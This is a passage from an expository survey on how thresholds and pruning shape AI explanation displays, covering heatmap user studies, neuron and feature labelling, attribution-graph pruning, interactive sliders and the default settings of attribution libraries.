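Small differences between scores matter to readers only if the better-scoring maps help them understand the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this with heatmaps whose correctness they could control in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). Their 200 participants saw jagged curves, each with a peak or a valley added at a random place. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The heatmap marked the stretch the AI had used but didn't show whether it contained a peak or a valley. Without the heatmap, the stretch was hard to find because the curves also had random bumps of a similar size.

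The researchers divided participants into four groups and shifted the highlight sideways by a different amount for each, so that between 55% and 100% of it covered the right stretch. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more and then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
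|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. People did clearly worse with 70% overlap than with 100%, but lowering the overlap to 55% made little further difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the true effect could be anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. If these results carry over to other maps, slightly improving a poor map may not help people, and whether slightly improving a good map helps is unclear.

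The averages combine very different individual results. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the two lower-overlap groups, 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw fully correct heatmaps.

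Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their experiment can't show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just didn't help. Their overlap percentages also can't be converted into pixel AP or relevance mass. They moved the highlight to a partly wrong place, whereas hiding the faint parts of a map leaves the rest where it was.

Kares and colleagues tested real attribution methods with 166 information technology graduates. Each person saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backprop for photographs from 12 categories, and estimated how often the classifier was right in each. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. The estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with Guided Backprop and 21.3 with LIME. Yet Guided Backprop, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, did best on four of the seven automatic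 metrics.

One of these metrics, which is close to relevance mass, measures the share of a map's attribution that falls inside a box around the object. Guided Backprop had the highest share, at 0.44, and Grad-CAM the lowest, at 0.39, although people made the best estimates with Grad-CAM. But within each of these two methods, people did better in the categories where the share was higher. An increase of 0.1 in the share was associated with a drop in error of about 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. With only 12 categories, something else could explain this, such as large, clear objects that are easy both to locate and to judge.

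This relationship is no reason to expect that hiding the faint parts of a map would help, even though doing so raises relevance mass. Kares and colleagues compared maps of different photographs, while Kuturin and colleagues raised the score for the same photographs by removing part of each map. Kuturin and colleagues ran no study with moderators, so it is unknown whether a moderator would judge the detector's verdicts better with the cut map or the full one.

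## Thresholds in tools for interpreting language models

Besides scoring the parts of an input, researchers study the parts inside a network to find out what each one responds to and how they combine to produce an answer. A language model has too many parts for anyone to examine them all, so their tools usually show only the strongest responses and connections.

Many of these tools display activations rather than attributions. An activation is the number a unit inside the network produces for an input. It measures how strongly the unit responds, but not whether the response affects the output. For example, a unit with an activation of 8 and a weight of 0.01 on the output contributes 0.08 to it, while a unit with an activation of only 1 but a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.5.

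### Naming the units of an image classifier

The practice of showing only the strongest activations is older than today's language models. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used it to give names to the units of image classifiers. Each unit in a convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of activations, the kind of feature map that Grad-CAM weights by gradients. Network Dissection uses the activations alone:

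1. Run the network on a collection of photographs labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark individual pixels.
2. For each unit, find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every photograph.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the photograph and turn it into a binary mask at that threshold.
4. Calculate the IoU between the unit's masks and those of each concept, over the whole collection.
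5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the requirement of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. The threshold in the second step partly explains why it is so low. If a unit's masks cover 0.5% of the total area and a concept covers 12.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, even if every pixel of the mask lies on the concept. The exact limit varies because Bau and colleagues leave out photographs without labels of the relevant kind, but a low IoU may mean only that the mask is much smaller than the concept.

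Bau and colleagues recruited raters online to check the names. The raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of one network, they accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The highlighted regions were again the most active ones, so the raters could not see whether a unit also responded weakly to something else.

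### Weaker activations and other concepts

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) sorted each unit's nonzero activations into five clusters, from weakest to strongest, and made a separate set of masks for each cluster. They then searched for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "black or blue or sky", that best matched each set.

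Many of the weakest activations had no specific meaning. Their labels were mostly colours or very general concepts, and the same few labels recurred across many units. When the researchers ran the method on untrained networks, every cluster got labels of this kind, so they treat these labels as defaults that the method returns when activations are random. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 network.

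| Activations | Units with default labels | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 (weakest) | 93% | 0.27 |
| Cluster 2 | 37% | 0.15 |
| Cluster 3 | 1% | 0.12 |
| Cluster 4 | 0% | 0.10 |
| Cluster 5 (strongest) | 0% | 0.09 |

The least meaningful labels have the highest IoU, probably because weak activations and broad labels both cover large areas. Choosing the activation range with the highest IoU would therefore produce the least meaningful labels.

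The three upper clusters almost never had default labels, and Network Dissection's threshold leaves out most of what they contain. Some units responded to the same thing throughout, but more specifically as the activation rose. For example, one responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts. Another unit's labels varied by cluster and included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. An earlier study by Mu and Andreas found that 31% of units responded to unrelated concepts at their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues found that about 85% did so across the full range. The exact figure means little, because they judged by hand which concepts were related, and five labels per unit give more opportunities for a mismatch than one. Still, a name based on the top 0.5% of activations is clearly incomplete for many units.

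Discarding weaker activations would matter less if the network used only the strongest ones. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a test that masks the activations in one range at a time and measures how much the predictions shift. In preliminary experiments, La Rosa and colleagues found that the network used several ranges.

### Features and the examples that represent them

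Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features instead. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers. A feature is a direction in the space of such lists, and its activation measures how far a token's list points that way. Researchers can find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to convert the list into a much longer one that is almost entirely zeros, and then to rebuild the original from it. Each position in the longer list corresponds to a feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studies autoencoders with up to 262,000 features, only a few dozen of which are typically active on any one token.

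Features come without names, so to work out what one represents, a researcher looks at a feature display, which shows short excerpts of text with each token shaded by the feature's activation. The shading within each excerpt is an ordinary heatmap. But if the software selects only the excerpts with the highest activations, it applies a threshold before it draws anything. The reader then sees fine differences among strong responses but doesn't see the excerpts where the feature responds only weakly.

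In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by adding excerpts from intermediate activation levels, down to zero. In one of their examples, a model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and one of the active features responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". A researcher who saw only the feature's strongest examples might name it after synergy and dismiss it as noise, although its weaker response is the relevant one on this prompt.

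Weak activations can also have large attributions. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, generated descriptions for all 458,752 neurons in one type of layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the text that activated each neuron most. They acknowledge that neurons with high attributions for a behaviour sometimes activated more weakly than they did on that text, so the descriptions might not cover what those neurons were doing.

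### Labels written by a second model

Nobody can read the displays for hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers give the examples in each display to a second language model and ask it for a short label. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the approach. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron in GPT-2, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, which OpenAI takes to mean that each explanation accounts for most of its neuron's top-activating behaviour.

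A score like this can overlook weak activations, just as the label can. If the examples used to write and test the label all come from the top of the range, ignoring weak activations doesn't lower its score. Choi and colleagues, for instance, test each description on the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations and five random ones.

Paulo and colleagues instead tested labels across the whole range. For each of more than 500 features, they used 100 excerpts in which the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 in which it was not. A third model, given only the label, did two tasks. In detection, it predicted whether the feature was active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it was given an excerpt with some tokens marked and predicted whether the marks were in the right places. The table gives median scores; chance is about 0.5.

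| What the labelling model received | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random examples in which the feature was active | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Examples spread evenly over the activation range | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Active tokens marked, no numbers | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Active tokens marked, with their activations | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The choice of examples had a modest effect on average, but a much larger one for some features. From one feature's strongest examples, the model wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When the examples came from the whole range, the label also included "buff" and Buffy, the television character, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another feature, the strongest examples produced the better label. They were clearly about food and leftovers, and the label scored 0.89. The wider sample produced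 a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57.

Labels based on the strongest examples were also better for ruling out text in which the feature was inactive, and they scored highest on another of the paper's measures, in which a small model compares the meaning of a label with that of the text. The best way to select examples may also depend on the kind of unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) developed a cheaper way for people to evaluate labels of vision neurons on a principled sample of inputs, and its 2026 supplement suggests that the most strongly activating inputs may describe sparse-autoencoder features better than they describe ordinary neurons.

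### Numbers or marks

The prompt also needs to show the labelling model which tokens activated the feature. OpenAI's original format listed every token with its activation, scaled from 0 to 10, and *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) uses a similar format. The alternative puts brackets around the active tokens and omits the numbers, so the labelling model receives a binary mask instead of a heatmap.

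Choi and colleagues switched to brackets because they found that their labelling model had difficulty with pairs of tokens and numbers. They bracket tokens above a certain quantile, which they adjust so that at least three tokens are marked. If a neuron responds to a single word, the brackets could therefore also mark two others that it hardly responds to. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) proposes several formats, including a compromise that brackets the highly active tokens and then lists their values, leaving out the many zeros.

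Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that adding the numbers to marked tokens makes little difference. It raised the median fuzzing and detection scores by 0.01 each, while the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores between about 0.65 and 0.86. Lai and Tan, who tested human readers, also found no clear difference between shaded and single-colour words.

But fuzzing and detection are poor tests of what the numbers could add. Both test only whether a feature is active, so a label that also described what makes it respond strongly would score no higher. Paulo and colleagues chose such tests deliberately, because a feature is inactive on nearly all text and predicting when it is active accounts for most of the variation in its activations. A simulation score would test the numbers better, because it compares predicted strengths with real ones. The comparison also doesn't cover numbers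 without marks, the format that Choi and colleagues abandoned. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that a later and broader analysis by Puri and colleagues sometimes contradicts Choi and colleagues' findings on prompt formats.

Some papers still mark active tokens without giving their activation values. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives GPT-4o the ten strongest examples of a feature, with the active tokens marked, and 15 examples of tokens on which the feature is inactive. This combines two thresholds, because the marked examples come only from the top of the activation range and the marks don't show how strongly the feature activates on each token. *DLM-Scope* (2026) keeps a little more information by listing its marked examples from strongest to weakest.

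### How an attribution graph becomes readable

Labels describe features one at a time, but researchers also want to know how features work together to produce a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues show this for a given prompt with an attribution graph. They first train a set of features to reproduce the output of the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons that do much of its processing. The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible next tokens, and error nodes for the part of the MLP output that the features don't reproduce. The value of an edge between two features is the source's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target. Like an attribution, it measures how much the source contributes to the target.

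Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, and scale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting table of edges A.
2. Add up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes, using B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. The strength of a path is the product of its edges.
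3. Use B to calculate each node's influence on the possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Rank the nodes by influence and keep them, from the top, up to 80% of the total.
5. Recalculate the influence in the smaller graph, and keep the strongest edges that together account for 98% of it.

This is a coverage rule, like the one Fong and Vedaldi use for pixels. As with images, taking absolute values discards the direction of an influence, so two paths that cancel each other out both count as influential.

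Ameisen and colleagues call their pruning thresholds "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt in which the model completes an acronym, they published the graph at four node thresholds. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from pruned nodes or errors.

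| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% removes 181 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17, or about 0.001 per node. Each node contributes little, but together they contribute more to completeness than the 28 nodes removed by lowering the threshold from 80% to 70%. Attributions for images have the same kind of long tail of small contributions.

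Readers often see much less than the pruned graph. It can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the most interesting ones. They leave out parts they consider necessary but boring, such as features that recognise a maths problem. They also deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the diagram explains, so the diagram, which is what most people will remember, has no coverage figure, while the default threshold comes with a percentage.

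Some information is missing at any threshold. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. When the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, it chose option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct. The graph also shows only active features, although an answer can depend on one feature suppressing another. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

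The graph describes the substitute features, and the original model may work differently. To check, the researchers switched off features in the original model on 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Influence is therefore a reasonable basis for pruning, but some pruned nodes may still be important.

### Ten weak paths

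A small invented example shows how pruning can remove the evidence that decides an answer. Suppose a model has to finish a formal letter after the word "Yours". It gives "sincerely" a score of 10 and its next choice, "always", a score of 8.5. Fourteen features contribute to the score for "sincerely", each directly:

| Features | Contribution to the score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closing of a letter | 4.0 | 40% |
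| The word "Yours" | 1.5 | 15% |
| An adverb comes next | 1.3 | 13% |
| End of a text | 1.1 | 11% |
| Ten features for different signs of formality | 0.21 each | 2.1% each |

For simplicity, the ranking includes only these features. The top four reach 79%. Adding any one of the ten formality features would bring the total to 81.1%, so the 80% rule removes them all. A researcher who reads the pruned graph will conclude that the model recognises the end of a letter and completes a stock phrase, regardless of tone.

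But together the ten features contribute 2.1 points, more than any other feature except the one for the closing of a letter. Without them, the score for "sincerely" would fall to 7.9, and the model would write "Yours always" instead, provided they don't affect the score for "always". The graph therefore keeps 79% of the influence but omits the features that explain the choice between the two words.

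Grouping the features before pruning would prevent this. Formality would then be a single node with a share of 21%, ranking second, and the 80% rule would keep it along with the closing of a letter and the word "Yours". But Ameisen and colleagues prune first and then group the remaining features, because someone has to look at them to see which belong together. If pruning removes a whole family of weak features, nobody can recognise it.

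The order of thresholding and grouping also matters in automated tools. *ADAG* (2026) keeps only neurons whose attribution exceeds a set fraction of the target, then sorts them into groups and has a language model describe each group. A 5% threshold would remove the ten formality features before the software could group them.

### What studies from 2026 found

Pruning with the same thresholds can leave graphs of different sizes. *DifFRACT* (2026) makes attribution graphs for an image generator that processes text and images in two separate streams, and prunes the graphs for both streams with thresholds of 80% and 98%. The median graph kept 310 nodes for targets in the image stream and 493 for those in the text stream. According to the paper, a few features dominate the image stream, while influence in the text stream is more evenly spread, so it takes more nodes to reach 80%. A reader comparing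 the two graphs might conclude that the text stream contains a more complicated mechanism, when the difference may lie in how evenly influence is spread.

A small graph can also reproduce a model's main answer without reproducing the rest of its output. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a network that best approximates the full model at each size. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reconstruct the output distribution for the most likely tokens. Researchers who check only whether a pruned network gives the same top answer may therefore accept one that no longer matches the full model on less likely answers.

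The way a graph is pruned can matter as much as its final size. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) repeatedly prunes a model's connections and retrains it until a behaviour depends on very few of them. The paper compares this procedure with shorter ones that reach the same number of connections and also include retraining. For circuits of 16 connections or fewer, the full procedure retained an accuracy of 0.965, compared with 0.450 for a five-stage cut and 0.026 for a single cut. Above 200 connections, the five-stage cut did about as well as the full procedure. These results show that a failed circuit of a given size is weak evidence that the behaviour needs more connections, since a better way of pruning might have found one that works. However, the circuits don't show how the original model worked, because retraining changes the model.

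Even without retraining, the method of selection matters. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* describes the usual trade-off between attribution patching, which estimates the importance of connections quickly but can give an unfaithful circuit, and edge pruning, which is more faithful but slow. Its method uses attribution to find a promising part of the network and edge pruning to refine it. This reportedly takes 46% less time without a loss of faithfulness, but edge pruning can only choose from the connections that attribution has kept.

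The units being pruned also affect the conclusion. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) pruned down to the level of individual neurons and found that many were irrelevant, even inside components that coarser methods had identified as important. A graph of whole components can therefore exaggerate how much of the network a task needs.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies why language models fail on realistic tests, offers two pruning rules. One applies the same threshold everywhere, and the other keeps a share of the total score in each pair of layers, because scores in different layers may not be on the same scale. The software then removes every node that no longer has a path to the final prediction. This makes the graph easy to follow, but it also guarantees that every remaining node leads to the prediction, whatever the model did. If a feature's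 only connection toward the prediction narrowly misses the cutoff, the feature is removed along with every node that reached the prediction only through it.

When researchers have a reference to compare against, they can at least choose the threshold systematically. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces which earlier parts of a conversation influenced later ones, and compares its graphs with reference graphs. It tests different thresholds on 30 conversations and applies the best, 0.85, to a separate set of 79. This avoids fitting the threshold to the test data, as Nguezet and colleagues did. At 0.85, however, almost no node keeps a third source, so a graph that shows two sources for a node isn't evidence that there were only two.

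*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test of which parts of a model can safely be removed. Pruning usually removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once and checks that the output stays the same. But if one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, while removing either one alone changes the score by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues divide a model's weights into simple pieces and train the division so that the unneeded pieces can safely be removed in any combination, wholly or partly. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combinations that do the most damage. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

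## Letting users move the threshold

A mask or pruned graph normally shows the result of one threshold that someone other than the reader chose. A slider lets readers choose the threshold themselves. As they move the slider, regions appear and disappear in an order that no single mask can show.

### What a moving threshold adds

Suppose a slider for the dog's ten regions starts above the highest score, with nothing visible. As the reader lowers the threshold, the head appears at 0.40, the leash at 0.20, the front legs at 0.10 and the body at 0.09. Lowering the threshold never hides a region, so each mask contains all the stricter ones. If M(t) is the set of regions visible at threshold t, the score of region i is

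a_i = sup{t : i ∈ M(t)},

which is the value at which the region first appears. In principle, a complete sweep therefore recovers every positive score in the heatmap, along with the ranking that a single mask discards.

In practice, the reader loses some of this information. If the slider moves in steps of 10% of the maximum, the front legs and the body appear together, and the reader can't tell which scored higher. If it moves by percentile, the reader learns the order of the scores but not the distances between them, because the leash would appear at the same point after the head whether it had half the head's score or 99% of it. The reader also has to remember what appeared when, whereas a heatmap shows everything at once. A contour map is a compromise that draws several slider positions in one picture.

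### A slider for bird photographs

*Interactivity x Explainability* tested such a slider with 24 people, all with academic or research affiliations. Six people had each combination of high or low expertise in machine learning and high or low expertise in birdwatching.

Each participant looked at 12 mock-up explanations of a bird classifier's predictions, made up of three kinds in four versions each. The kinds were heatmaps, bar charts of concepts such as "wings", and prototypes, which are typical image regions learned from the training photographs. One version was static, one had a slider, one named the parts of the bird when the participant pointed at them, and one had menus for changing the bird's features, such as the colour of its wings, and seeing how the prediction and the explanation changed.

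The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM on a ResNet-18 network (Panigrahi, *Supplementary Materials*, 2025). The researchers used only photographs that the network had classified correctly with confidence above 0.99, so the study can't show whether a slider helps people find the cause of a network's mistake.

The slider version of the heatmaps replaced the colours with a binary mask that grew or shrank, because a mask on top of the colours would have made the photograph hard to see. Participants had about two minutes with each explanation and named the most and least important parts of the bird. At the end, they rated the four versions on a five-point scale.

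Participants agreed significantly more with the statement "There was too much information provided" for the slider version than for the static one (p = .015). Yet 12 participants said that the slider made explanations less overwhelming because they could control how much was visible. Eight used it to remove information and seven to add it gradually.

The rating and the comments are compatible if the slider version contains more information in total but shows less of it at a time. Participants also gave one rating for all three kinds of explanation, so the complaint may not have been about heatmaps.

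The paper reports no significant difference in how well participants felt they understood the model, but the questionnaire in its appendix has no statement about understanding the model. The closest is "It was difficult to read the explanation", so this result may be about how easy the explanation was to read. With 24 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate difference. The paper doesn't report how often participants named the right parts of the bird, which would have shown whether the slider helped them read the map.

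The researchers caution that the slider version is not directly comparable to the static heatmap because it lacked the heatmap's colour gradient. Participants gained control of the threshold but lost the gradient, and these two changes could have opposite effects. A fairer experiment would test a heatmap and a mask, each with and without a slider. The heatmap's slider could move p0, the score at which the colour scale starts.

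### A grid of yes and no

The tool in *IKIWISI* (Islam, Reza and colleagues, 2025) lets users control what a binary display contains rather than its threshold. It helps people judge how reliably a vision-language model recognises objects in a video. Its intended users include sighted companions of blind people who want to check a model before anyone relies on it for navigation.

The tool draws a grid with up to 16 video frames as columns and up to 16 objects as rows. A cell is green if the model reports the object in that frame and red if it doesn't. Users choose the objects, and can include "spy" objects that they know are absent, such as snow. A good model should produce an entirely red row for these.

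The grid shows outputs, not attributions. A green cell for "crosswalk" means the model reported a crosswalk, but it doesn't show which part of the frame led to that answer. The designers still faced the same choice between a binary and a graded display.

They showed sketches of six designs to six pilot participants, four of whom were experts in machine learning and computer vision. The alternatives included histograms of confidence scores and a series of confusion matrices, which are tables that count each type of error. The experts liked the detail in the matrices, but all six chose the red and green grid because it was simple and didn't require interpreting confidence scores. The participants discussed the sketches together and had no working version to try, so their choice shows which display looked easiest to use, not which led to the best judgements.

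In the main study, 15 people each rated five models on five video clips. Three were real models: GPV-1, BLIP and GPT4V. The fourth used a coin toss for each cell, and the fifth gave the correct labels. Participants did not know which was which. Islam and colleagues compared the ratings with each model's F1 score, calculated against the correct labels.

When ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the median was 0.32 for the coin toss and 0.73 for the correct labels. Across the three real models, ratings and F1 scores had an R² of 0.90, where 1 means that all points lie on a straight line. With only three points, an R² this high would occur about one time in five even if ratings and F1 scores were unrelated.

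For the objects that participants chose, R² was 0.83 across all models except the coin toss. The fit used median ratings within ranges of F1, which hides much of the variation between individual ratings. The study is good evidence that people can use the grid to tell a very good model from a random one. It is weaker evidence that they can rank similar models, and BLIP's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either of the other two real models.

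The coin toss sometimes did fairly well by luck, but users did not rate it higher when it did (R² = 0.04). Islam and colleagues take this to mean that users can recognise randomness. It also suggests that users were judging the pattern, not just counting correct cells. A coin toss produces something like a checkerboard, which participants quickly marked down. Rows of a single colour raised participants' trust before they had inspected the cells, and they often checked only the first one or two.

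The missing confidence scores matter because a threshold can create both patterns. Suppose a model's confidence that a frame contains a lamp post varies between 0.48 and 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, the row flickers between red and green, although the model's estimate has barely changed. A row that stays at 0.51 is as solidly green as one that stays at 0.99. Graded colours would show that the model was unsure in both the flickering row and the row at 0.51. Islam and colleagues point out that closed commercial models often don't provide confidence scores, and suggest adding them in future versions.

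### Stopping where the picture looks right

People who can adjust an explanation can keep adjusting it until it matches their preconceptions. *Interactivity x Explainability* raises this risk of confirmation bias for its menus, which users might use to keep editing the bird. The study did not measure whether anyone used them in this way.

A slider can also tempt users to stop at the threshold that supports what they already believe. A developer who expects the model to recognise dogs by their heads can stop at 0.30 and see only the head. Another, who suspects that the model relies on the leash, can stop at 0.15, where the leash looks as important as the head. A third, who trusts the model, can go down to 0.08, where three of the four visible regions belong to the dog. Each developer could save their picture as evidence, although all three pictures come from the same scores.

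The slider limits how far this can go. Ten regions allow 1,023 selections, but the slider for the dog can produce only nine, because the regions always appear in the same order. No setting shows the front legs without the leash. Someone who wants to believe that the model ignores the leash can hide it only by hiding everything except the head. Users of the red and green grid have more freedom, because they can pick any objects and click on cells to correct the model's mistakes. Some participants corrected every mistake, and Islam and colleagues had to remind them that this did not improve the model. The researchers had also added a bar chart of the number of corrections in each frame.

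Some indirect evidence suggests that people would use a slider this way. The ophthalmologists who had already made a diagnosis preferred drawings that showed less, so doctors with a slider might well hide a region that doesn't fit their diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues' slider prototype carries a similar risk when a designer chooses the setting.

The slider's starting position probably matters too. If it starts with everything visible, the first developer will see the leash disappear before only the head is left. If it starts with nothing visible, the developer can stop at the head and never find out about the leash. Showing the coverage (40% for the head alone) next to the slider would help in both cases.

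Researchers could test this with a classifier that has a known fault, like the one that relied on snow to recognise wolves. They would ask participants which features they expect the model to use, start the slider at a random position, and record where each person stops. If people with different expectations stop in different places on the same map, that would be evidence of confirmation bias. If the stopping point depends mainly on the starting point, the default setting influences the result more than the user's beliefs do.

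### Default settings in common software

*Interactivity x Explainability* recommends a default view that is informative enough for people who never touch the controls. Many readers have no controls and see whatever the plotting software draws unless a programmer has changed its settings.

Captum, an attribution library from Meta, draws a heatmap of absolute values by default, discarding the signs, and adds no colour bar, according to its source code as of June 2026. It also gives full colour to the highest scores that together hold 2% of the total attribution, rather than clipping at a percentile of the pixels. On the fireboat photograph, this rule would clip fewer than about 130 pixels, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues' limit affects about 10,000 in an image of a million pixels. Captum's default would therefore leave much more of the long tail too faint to see.

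Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service for running models, has much stronger defaults. As of August 2026, Google Cloud's *ExplanationSpec* lists outlines as the default drawing for Integrated Gradients, with only positive attributions and no photograph underneath. The defaults exclude attributions below the 62nd percentile and set an upper limit at the 99.9th. The documentation's wording suggests that the service removes attributions above that limit, in which case the drawing lacks the strongest 0.1% of pixels, or about 1,000 in an image of a million. But the service may only cap them, which would leave those pixels visible.

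A programmer who copies Google's example gets a different picture from one who leaves the settings blank. Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings*, also as of August 2026, has a sample for Integrated Gradients with a lower limit of 70 and a grey copy of the photograph underneath. For XRAI, a method that scores regions instead of pixels, Google recommends starting with no clipping, because the colours already distinguish strong areas from weak ones.

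SHAP, a library that divides a prediction among the parts of the input, shows the sign of each part's contribution in red or blue. In older code that Snyk, a software-security company, reproduced in 2024, the colour scale ends at the 99.9th percentile of the absolute values, and a grey copy of the photograph lies underneath at an opacity of 0.15. At least one version of SHAP's page for the plotting function lists no setting for the colour limit, so a programmer would have to read the code to learn about it.

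Some smaller libraries work differently. A 2024 copy of TruLens' *Visualization Methods* describes a mask that dims everything at or below the 50th percentile. DIANNA fits its colours to the full range of scores without clipping.

| Software | As of | Default drawing | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | June 2026 | Heatmap of absolute values | Kept | Top 2% of total attribution clipped |
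| Google Cloud (Integrated Gradients) | August 2026 | Outlines, positive only | Excluded below the 62nd percentile | Excluded above the 99.9th percentile |
| SHAP (older code) | 2024 | Red and blue heatmap | Kept | Clipped at the 99.9th percentile |
| TruLens | 2024 | Mask, positive only | Dimmed up to the 50th percentile | Kept |

The lower limits alone would change which of the dog's regions are visible. Google's default of 62 keeps the head, the leash, the front legs and the body. Raising it to the sample value of 70 removes the body, and lowering it to TruLens's limit of 50 adds the patch of grass.

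Defaults can also mislead people who compare several maps. In *introduce max_val parameter in image plot #2848*, a request on GitHub, a SHAP user described trying to follow how the explanation of a single image changed as a model was trained. The colour scale changed with every plot, so the sequence made no visual sense. SHAP's *What's Changed* lists a new setting for the top of the scale in version 0.47.0. Programmers can now give all their maps the same scale, but they have to know that the default may not do so.
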